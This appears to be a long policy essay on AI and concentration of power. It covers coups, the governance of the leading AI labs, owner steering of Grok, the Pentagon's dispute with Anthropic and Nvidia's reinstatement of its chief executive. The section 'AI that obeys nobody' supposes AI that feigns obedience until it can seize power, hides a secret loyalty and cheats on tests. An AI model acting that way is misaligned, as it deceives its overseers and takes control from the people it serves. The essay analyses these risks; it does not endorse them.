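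One weak point in the comparison with oil is that oil doesn't determine how a government treats people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who fear a revolt share more of the money. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and it has put its oil income into a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

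These examples suggest that AI revenue would do the least harm in countries that already had strong institutions. They are less encouraging about autocracies, because a ruler with AI surveillance and robot police has less to fear from a revolt than the Sultan of Oman did.

An AI company may also find its profits harder to protect than an oil company does, because competitors can train cheaper models but can't create cheaper oil fields. If competition is strong enough, most of the gains go to customers through lower prices, leaving no large profits for a government or owner to rely on. Governments would then have to tax the customers. On the other hand, oil runs out and still needs some workers to pump it, so advanced AI could make a government even less dependent on its people than oil does.

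The resource curse is also disputed, and the term covers more than one claim. In *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, Frankel (2026) rejects the claim that rising American oil and gas production must crowd out manufacturing, citing experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway. His argument is about industry and does not settle whether resource money makes governments less accountable.

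Rich democracies also spend large sums on people who produce little taxable income. Retired people get pensions and health care partly because they vote in large numbers, which is good evidence that votes can protect people who are no longer economically useful. But these governments still depend on workers, many of whom have parents drawing pensions or expect to draw one themselves. No country has yet held an election when its government needed almost nobody's labour.

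Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a future in which AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely outcome that would do great harm, and he thinks AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### Resistance before the technology arrives

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out politics. He says that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, such as companies using their profits to weaken regulation, which raises their profits further. He thinks they neglect feedback in the other direction, in which people notice what is happening, organise and change course. In his view, they describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful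 opposition, which hardly fits what historians know about earlier technologies.

Jedlička also argues that people will respond to what they expect AI to do, as in a bank run, where customers' belief that a bank will fail can make it fail. If enough workers expect to become unnecessary, they may strike or elect a hostile government while companies still need them. He calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity", and he thinks the most serious disruptions may come from people's expectations of advanced AI as well as from the technology itself.

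This is a strong point against the premise that courts and voters won't react in time, because the reaction could begin early. A strike threat is strongest while employers still need their workers. But Jedlička offers mechanisms and historical comparisons rather than probabilities, and he doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. An early reaction also wouldn't always spread power more widely. A president who expected an AI company to become more powerful than the state might take it over first, and the public might cheer, as some investors did when Russia arrested Khodorkovsky.

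Resistance would also be harder if several dangers arrived together. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, economic disempowerment could weaken resistance to a seizure of power, and confusion about what is true could stop people from noticing it. Hadshar takes seriously the objection that almost everyone would lose if a tiny group took control, including some of today's elites and the staff of AI companies that had fallen behind. These elites and staff have money and expertise that would make them useful allies. But most Peruvians also stood to lose from Montesinos's bribes, and they could do little until they knew about the bribes.

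### Rivals, factories and the law

If AI gives one person great power, others could use AI to stop him. Filan raised this point with Davidson, who had already considered why arms manufacturers don't overthrow governments. Davidson knew of no case of one doing so with its own weapons. The manufacturers need soldiers to use their weapons, and several of them supply each army, so they would have to conspire. The closest cases were in poor countries, such as when an American fruit company helped arrange a coup in a "banana republic".

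Competition between AI companies would preserve the second of these protections. If half of an army's systems ran on a rival's AI, no company could be sure of winning. Models with published weights would also help, by letting newspapers, courts and opposition parties use AI nearly as good as the government's. But competition may not last. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led a well-known test of scientific reasoning. The coup report predicted that rising costs would reduce the number of competitors, with a single model costing more than a billion dollars to train by early 2027.

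Having equally good AI wouldn't help someone who had nowhere to use it. An opposition party might have the same model as the president, but it couldn't install the model in the army's robots, while the president could because of his office. Davidson also points out that a secret plotter wouldn't need all the robots. If 10 percent were loyal to him and the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis, he could win the way officers do when they seize a radio station. Having several suppliers therefore protects a country only if some of their systems would actively defend the constitution.

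The need for factories and laboratories would slow some of these plans more than others. A company that wanted to build a secret army would need materials, electricity and working robots, and people nearby might notice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that progress would be slower in fields that depend on expensive or lengthy experiments. The coup report argues that AI could speed up manufacturing as well as design, but this is one of its more speculative claims. A government would face less of a problem because it already buys weapons openly and doesn't need robots to read people's messages or prosecute its critics. Governments often leave laws unenforced because they lack staff, and cheap AI would let them enforce every minor rule against their opponents.

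That possibility also limits how much a law-abiding AI would help. If military robots refused illegal orders, a sudden coup would become much harder, and Forethought recommends such a rule. But an ambitious leader may stay within the law or change it first. Russia broke up Yukos mainly through the tax code, and an AI that followed the law might have calculated the company's tax bills without objecting. In a constitutional crisis, the courts and the president may disagree about what the law is. An AI that does nothing until they settle the dispute could still help coup plotters, who need most of the army not to intervene.

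### AI that obeys nobody

Many researchers worry less about coups that use AI than about misaligned AI, which pursues goals nobody intended and might take power for itself. AI that won't reliably obey its owner seems a poor tool for a coup. Davidson ranks a takeover by AI as the most important danger and coups that use AI as perhaps the second, but he thinks extra work on preventing coups may do more good because fewer people are doing it.

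Misalignment would prevent a coup only if the plotters knew the AI was misaligned. A president who could see that the robots were unreliable wouldn't trust them with the army. But researchers worry most about AI that seems obedient until it has enough power to stop obeying. The president might use such an AI to take over the country, and the AI might then take control from him. Solving alignment would prevent the AI from doing this, but it would also give him an AI he could trust to carry out a coup.

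Filan found some hope in the risk that a secretly loyal AI would pose to the company that trained it. A company that had taught an AI to hide its loyalty should wonder whether the AI was also hiding something from the company. Even a chief executive who was 95 percent confident that the AI was loyal to him would be taking a one-in-twenty risk of handing power to a machine, even though he already has a comfortable life.

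Davidson was only partly persuaded. He argued that the company could use private tests that the AI had never learned to cheat. The company might also have decided to sell the model widely despite some risk of misalignment, and adding a secret loyalty might then not seem much more dangerous. But he accepted that a plotter would want to get the AI into the army before a rival company did, and that an executive who feared misalignment would hesitate. The protection this fear provides depends on what executives believe about their own models, and an overconfident executive would be the most likely to go ahead.

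## Who controls the leading AI companies

An overconfident chief executive is more dangerous if nobody can dismiss him. Founders of Google, Meta and xAI hold enough votes to choose the directors who could dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the power to choose directors largely to bodies that are supposed to put a public mission ahead of profit.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who can overrule them | Date |
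|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The Foundation can remove any director, and other shareholders can remove a few | October 2025 |
| Anthropic | A trust elects four of the seven, and the founders control the vote on the other three | The trust can remove its four directors, but founders and employees together can overrule the trust | November 2026 |
| Google (Alphabet) | Shareholders, with Larry Page and Sergey Brin holding just over half the votes | Page and Brin, if they agree | 2025 |
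| Meta | Shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding about 61 percent of the votes | Zuckerberg | 2025 |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Shareholders, with Elon Musk holding 85.1 percent of the votes | Musk | May 2026 |

### Founders with ten votes a share

In 2019, about two-thirds of the votes cast by Meta's outside shareholders were for replacing Zuckerberg with an independent chairman. The proposal failed because Zuckerberg had more votes than all the outside shareholders combined. At Google, Page and Brin have a majority only when they vote together, so if they disagreed, other shareholders would decide. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, spent years asking for a legal structure that would make it more independent, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal.

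Musk has stronger control over xAI, which merged with his social network X in 2025 and with his rocket company SpaceX in 2026. SpaceX sold shares to the public that June. Its Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares ten. Musk held 12.3 percent of Class A and 93.6 percent of Class B, which gave him 85.1 percent of the votes (investingLive 2026, citing the prospectus of 20 May).

Those three percentages are enough to estimate how much of the company he owned. If there are b Class B shares for every Class A share, then

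(0.123 + 9.36b) / (1 + 10b) = 0.851,

so b is about 0.86. Of every 100 SpaceX shares, about 54 are Class A and 46 are Class B. Musk has 6.6 of the Class A shares, with 6.6 votes, and 43.2 of the Class B shares, with 432 votes. He therefore has about 438 of the 515 votes but slightly under half of the shares.

SpaceX then raised as much as $85.7 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, issuing roughly five new shares for every 100 existing ones. If these were all Class A shares, Musk's share of the equity fell to about 47 percent, while his share of the votes fell only to 84 percent. He could also sell most of his holding without losing control. If Class B shares lose their extra votes when their owner sells them, as such shares usually do, he would still have a majority of the votes with about 12 percent of the company.

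Other reports give lower figures for Musk. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) put his holding at 42 percent of the equity and 79 percent of the votes, perhaps because it counted shares that SpaceX had promised but not yet issued. Either way, he has a comfortable majority of the votes.

SpaceX's board also cannot remove Elon Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. Only a majority of the Class B votes can do that, according to the prospectus passage quoted in *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026). Musk holds nearly all of those votes, so no one can remove him without his consent. CalPERS, California's public pension fund, and two New York officials had objected to SpaceX's planned rules after reading about them in the press. Every provision they criticised appeared in the prospectus, Fortune (2026) reported.

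### The OpenAI Foundation

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation owned 26 percent of the company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent, and employees, former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them.

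The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes protections for this arrangement. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or, with some exceptions for acquisitions, create new shares that can vote on directors. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Foundation must also give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors. This gives the state time to go to court, though not a veto.

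Other shareholders also have some power over the board. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by critics of the change, points out that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. In October 2025, shareholders other than the Foundation held 74 percent of the company, or 47 percent without Microsoft. If each share carries one vote, they could remove directors against the Foundation's wishes only with Microsoft's help, and the Foundation would then choose the replacements.

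A bigger weakness is that the Foundation and the company share most of their directors. In October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. If that board approved a dangerous release, most of the people with the power to dismiss its members would be those same members. The Foundation's directors also choose their own successors, so no shareholder or voter can replace them.

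The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The OpenAI Foundation later appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on the same terms. It also appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince, both chief executives of financial companies, to both boards. Not For Private Gain still considers the result much better than OpenAI's first proposal, which would have left the nonprofit with no control over the company.

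These terms could change. One commentator told Fortune (2026) that they wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because it was making a stock market listing difficult.

### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic's founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust control different votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of stock. Only Class A is for sale to the public, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

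The trust holds a Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders holds a Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share carries any right to profits. Strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as Class A but normally no vote. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which can vote on only a few matters.

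Anthropic's seven founders own between 9 and 13 percent of the company, much less than their share of the votes. Each had between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares at the end of September, counting some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offering price of $83, their combined stock was worth about $141 billion, and the company was worth $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares it had yet to issue. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of them can decide if a simple majority is enough.

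NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't directly dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. But the trust's four directors could outvote the other three and dismiss him. The founders' 50.1 percent wouldn't stop them, because it doesn't apply to electing or removing the trust's directors.

So it matters who can change the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

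The founders' special vote is temporary. If fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust would then no longer face an alliance of founders and employees, about a year and a half after the number of founders fell below three. Anthropic would also split its board into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit rules if someone who didn't share its mission acquired the Class T stock.

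Anthropic and OpenAI have protected themselves from ordinary shareholders more than from their own insiders. An investor who wanted to weaken safety testing would have little power at either company, but only the board could stop a chief executive who wanted to do the same. At both companies, the chief executive is a member of that board.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board has already tried to use its power to dismiss a chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the nonprofit that then controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do this. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board, and the other investors couldn't elect or remove a director.

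Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. On Monday Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the jobs unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on a new board with two outsiders.

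The directors controlled the nonprofit, but they couldn't make anyone keep working for it. Microsoft had the money to hire the staff, the computers they would need and broad rights to use OpenAI's technology, so a mass resignation would have moved much of the company to Microsoft. The employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. It isn't possible to say how many signed the letter threatening to resign out of loyalty to Altman and how many signed to protect their savings.

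The board's legal power still gave it some leverage. Altman needed the directors' agreement to return, and to get it he gave up his board seat and accepted an investigation. In March 2024 OpenAI reported that the investigators, from the law firm WilmerHale, had found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his dismissal. Altman then rejoined the board.

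The crisis could be repeated at Anthropic, where the trust could win a vote to dismiss Amodei and then face the same threat of resignations from staff. On Mowshowitz's reading, employees who sided with the founders could overrule the trust even without resigning. But as long as a company needs its staff, they can also restrain a founder whom no shareholder can dismiss, such as Musk, by threatening to resign.

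### Steering what Grok says

Grok is the best-documented test of whether an owner can change what a chatbot tells the public. Besides the February 2025 instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, two other well-known cases occurred that year.

On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including one about baseball. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had changed the chatbot's prompt without authorisation, and that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts and to monitor the system around the clock. Many people suspected Musk because he had often made similar claims about South Africa. xAI didn't name the person responsible, and no public evidence shows that Musk ordered the change.

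In July xAI instructed Grok, in its published prompt, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Two days later Grok was praising Hitler on X. xAI deleted the line and apologised. It blamed a code update that restored old instructions for 16 hours, including one to "tell it like it is", and led Grok to echo users' extremist posts. The instructions are known to have existed, since xAI published or acknowledged them. Its account of how they caused the posts is plausible, but outsiders couldn't test it.

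The clearest evidence of Musk's own influence is what he wrote in public. That same week, Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was polarisation fuelled by misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. According to the New York Times, the next version of Grok named low fertility rates, one of Musk's favourite subjects. Nobody has published an order from Musk to an engineer, but he promised to change the answer and the company then changed it.

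An owner with well-known opinions may influence a model without anyone at the company intending it. Users who asked Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict noticed that it searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering. The programmer Simon Willison found no instruction in its prompt to do this. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and had looked for its maker's. The company then changed the prompt to discourage this.

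Tests suggest that xAI moved Grok's politics, but unevenly. The New York Times put 41 political questions from a polling organisation to several versions of Grok. Between May and July 2025, Grok's answers moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. Promptfoo, a company that tests AI systems, reported in July that Grok 4 was left of centre but to the right of most of the rival models it tested. It also found that Grok 4 was unusually harsh about Musk's companies. Promptfoo used AI models to grade the answers, so its idea of the centre is debatable.

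An owner can therefore change a model's answer overnight and shift its politics somewhat within weeks. These cases became public partly because Grok posts its answers on X, where anyone can compare them.

### Who can stop the supply

An AI developer's owners can decide what its model does only if the company has chips and computers to run it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each layer of this supply chain is. The study uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the market shares:

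HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

If three firms have 50, 30 and 20 percent of a market, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400, or 3,800. A monopoly scores 10,000. US agencies call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

| Layer | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
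|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19 percent | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63 percent (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74 percent (top three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57 percent | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90 percent (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100 percent (ASML) | About 10,000 | 1 |

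One firm also supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models. Akimitsu gives no concentration index for this market, but the square of that firm's share would alone add almost 7,400 points to the index. Further up the supply chain, China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need.

The figure for models is the least reliable. It comes from OpenRouter, a service through which programmers send requests to many companies' models, and it leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. If one chatbot had 60 percent of the public's use, the index for that market would be at least 3,600. The public's use is what matters for the danger that an owner will hide a scandal from the public, so the study doesn't show that competition between developers would prevent it. Akimitsu's index for models is also very different when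 calculated by the nationality of frontier developers. It is about 5,500, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese.

Akimitsu mainly argues that the most concentrated layers are dangerous because someone could cut off the supply, even if the price never rose. A rise in an input's price increases a product's cost roughly in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price would make the chip less than 1 percent more expensive, but nobody could make the chip without any gallium. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

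Control of chips or computing can matter more than shares in a developer. Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic's stock at its offering price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Neither can outvote the founders or the trust. But both also rent computing power to Anthropic, and a company that loses access to its computers has to turn customers away within hours. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year.

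A supplier has less direct power over an AI company than an owner does. ASML can't change a chatbot's prompt, and most of its customers are chipmakers, who can't either. It can only refuse to sell, and a government that licenses its exports can force it to refuse. To influence an AI company's decisions, a supplier or government would have to threaten to cut off supply and make the company believe the threat. Market share alone isn't enough to judge whether such a threat would be credible, since contracts may forbid it and the supplier might lose as much as its customer.

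Musk may have power over a competitor that buys computing from his company. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, the owner of Grok, $1.25 billion a month for computing. That is $15 billion a year, and Anthropic would struggle to replace so much capacity quickly. But cutting Anthropic off would also cost SpaceX a lot of revenue, since the company, including xAI, brought in only $18.67 billion in 2025.

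## How the US government has sought control over AI companies

SpaceX could hurt Anthropic by refusing to sell it computing power. The US government held no shares in Anthropic, but in 2026 the Pentagon put pressure on the company by refusing to buy from it and by forbidding defence contractors to use its models in their work for the military.

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, who research AI governance, predicted that the US government would gain control of private AI companies mostly by building up contracts, vetoes, minority stakes and security rules, rather than by taking the companies over. They called this "soft nationalisation".

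### A forecast from 2024

Cheng and Katzke noted that private American companies lead the world in AI. They expected AI to matter greatly for cyberattacks and weapons, and US governments had prioritized military and technological superiority for decades. They therefore expected officials to want a growing say in what AI companies build, whom they sell to and how customers use the products.

Cheng and Katzke expected the government to start with mild measures, add stronger ones as its fears grew, and take over the companies only as a last resort. Others had predicted that the government would merge the companies into a single project, like the one that built the atomic bomb. Cheng and Katzke thought this unlikely because the industry had more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants, and because officials would worry that a takeover would slow research.

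Cheng and Katzke listed thirteen groups of measures, most running from mild to intrusive, but didn't recommend any of them. To influence a company's management, for example, the government could send advisers, then require a joint committee, then require seats on the board, and finally approve the company's executives, as happened at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. To influence sales, it could ask for a list of major customers, require approval for large contracts, or make a government agency the only distributor.

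They have been right so far that the government wouldn't nationalise the leading companies outright. It's harder to give them credit for their other predictions, because the list was so long that almost anything the government did would have matched something on it. They also didn't foresee which side would want limits on the use of AI. They thought officials might ban some kinds of surveillance or autonomous weapons, but in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company insisted on such limits and the Pentagon demanded that it drop them.

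### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use" of Anthropic's model, Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

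The Pentagon's position has a good democratic argument behind it. Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and a company that adds its own restrictions is making rules for the state that no voter approved. A tank's manufacturer doesn't decide where the army drives it. The argument for Anthropic's position is that the law permits some things only because they used to be impractical. An agency might lawfully buy the location records of millions of people but lack the staff to read them. If AI can read them all, something close to mass surveillance becomes possible without any change in the law. Anthropic's refusal also left the Pentagon free to buy another company's model.

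In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put government orders first, to get Claude without the restrictions. It also threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger. It's unclear whether the act lets the government make a company retrain a model, rather than just supply a product it already sells.

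The Pentagon went ahead with the supply chain designation. On 27 February President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth issued a formal decision, finding that keeping Claude in military systems was a significant risk and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

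Any customer may stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes. The ban on contractors using Claude for military work went further, because it used the Pentagon's power over companies that had no part in the dispute. An aircraft maker could still use Claude for its airliners, but would need another model to write software for a fighter jet.

Anthropic could afford to refuse because the contract was tiny compared with the $1.1 trillion valuation at which it offered its shares later that year. A start-up that got most of its revenue from the Pentagon would have been in a much weaker position.

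### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, set aside one of them. The law behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin ruled that the law didn't cover a company enforcing the terms of its contract in good faith. She also called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

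The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains Claude not to do certain tasks, whatever its motives. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" isn't the kind of risk the law describes, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as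 supply chain risk*.

There was little evidence that Anthropic might interfere with a system already in use. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the company's model for government customers, after delivery. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited the model's supposed refusals of government requests, although Anthropic later resolved those problems.

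The ruling may affect other companies. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that the government could use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants to do. All the leading AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, so by Katsas's reasoning they all manipulate their products. But the Pentagon would still have to find a significant risk, and the majority also relied on the unresolved contract dispute, so the threat is probably limited to companies that dispute the Pentagon's terms.

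By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling. In the meantime the ban on defence work remains in force, though the ruling doesn't stop the rest of the federal government from buying Claude.

The government could punish Anthropic for refusing to drop its restrictions, but the company still hadn't agreed to drop them when the appeals court ruled, almost seven months after Trump's announcement. A controlling owner could have ordered the company to drop them.

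### Limits on new models, and an accord

In mid-2026 the government also ordered that access to particular models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, be cut off. Like a regulation, the order came from outside the company, but it applied only to Anthropic's products rather than to every model with the same abilities. OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, which is weaker evidence of state control than an order because companies often restrict early access for their own reasons.

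Since 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic have also had voluntary agreements that let a federal institute test their models before release. These agreements let officials learn early what a model can do, but give them no formal power to stop its release. A company may still hesitate to refuse testing if it needs a government contract or licence.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic. The companies promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee their work, and Trump said he would name someone to supervise the arrangement. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary. It isn't regulation in the sense used here, because it has no legal penalties. But it resembles a general law more than the ban on Anthropic does, because six companies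 made the same promises in public.

### Five percent of OpenAI, or half

Trump was talking about a government stake in OpenAI in June 2026. According to July reports, Sam Altman, its chief executive, had discussed proposing a 5 percent stake for the government (Mint, 2026). He also suggested that other leading AI companies put similar stakes into a government-run fund so that the public could share in the industry's growth. No deal has been announced. If OpenAI donated the shares, the government wouldn't need to ask Congress for money, though federal agencies generally need a law that allows them to accept gifts.

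A 5 percent government stake would bring little control even if the shares carried ordinary votes, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. It would also change little about who can remove them, because removal takes two-thirds of the shareholders' votes. If OpenAI had issued enough new shares in October 2025 to give the government 5 percent, the government and all the investors other than Microsoft and the Foundation would together have had about 49.7 percent, so they would still have needed Microsoft's votes to remove a director without the Foundation's support.

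Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which Congress hasn't passed, calls for a public stake of 50 percent. This stake would have a much firmer legal basis than a private arrangement between Altman and Trump, because Congress would have debated and approved it. The Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, but to enact the bill they would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. If the government took the shares without paying for them, the owners could argue that the Constitution entitles them to compensation.

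If the government owned half of a company's shares, it wouldn't necessarily have half of the votes. Suppose SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave the government half of its equity in new shares with one vote each. By the earlier estimate of its shareholdings, for every 105 shares that existed after SpaceX's stock market listing, there are about 520 votes, because Elon Musk holds many shares with ten votes each. SpaceX would issue 105 new shares to match them, so the government would have 105 of 625 votes, or about 17 percent, while Musk would have about 70 percent. A law could give the government more control by requiring shares with more votes, or seats on the board, so its voting terms would matter more than the 50 percent stake.

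### How Nvidia's chief executive got his job back

The government's influence over Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, is harder to classify. US officials have investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, smuggled them to China.

*Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that many current and former employees, investors and other supporters, including Musk, signed a petition for Huang's return. On 16 November Trump said he "would certainly not mind" if Huang came back. The next day the board rejected Huang's offer to return.

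The White House spent the following weekend trying to change the directors' minds. Trump used Vice-President JD Vance as his emissary to the board, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *Trump tapped Vance as emissary to Nvidia board to ease concerns*. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that officials also offered the company assurances. On Sunday Trump publicly called for Huang's reinstatement. Semafor reported that he dialled into a board meeting. Trump wouldn't confirm this but said he was "represented at the board". On Monday, 23 November, the directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, and Trump told CNBC that the board had "decided to do what we wanted them to do".

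Trump had reason to exaggerate his influence, so Nvidia's statement is better evidence. *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) quotes the company as saying that input from senior levels of the government made its board confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports Trump's claim that the attorney general knew of no proof that Huang had broken the law.

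Trump had said earlier that month that the FBI was investigating. An ordinary shareholder with a tenth of Nvidia could have voted against its directors but couldn't have told them what federal investigators had found. The government could, because it was investigating the alleged spying and enforcing the export rules that Nvidia might have broken.

The directors had business reasons to want Huang back too. Nvidia's shares opened at $165.57 after the announcement, up 33 percent from about $124. But the board had already rejected him while the petition was gathering signatures, and the new information Nvidia mentioned was the government's assurance. The White House probably made a difference, although nobody outside the boardroom can say how large. There is no public evidence that officials threatened the company.

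Two House committees questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, in private on 1 December. Their members complained afterwards that he often couldn't remember or didn't know, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The next day Nvidia's general counsel told the same committees that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job in government relations while he was travelling with Trump in China. A senior Democrat said Jensen Huang hadn't mentioned this.

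Huang then testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. According to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*, he said that Trump had called him twice after Huang resigned to ask about his family, and that he didn't believe Trump expected anything in return for helping him. His testimony doesn't settle whether Trump expects something, since Huang got his job back and can't know Trump's intentions.

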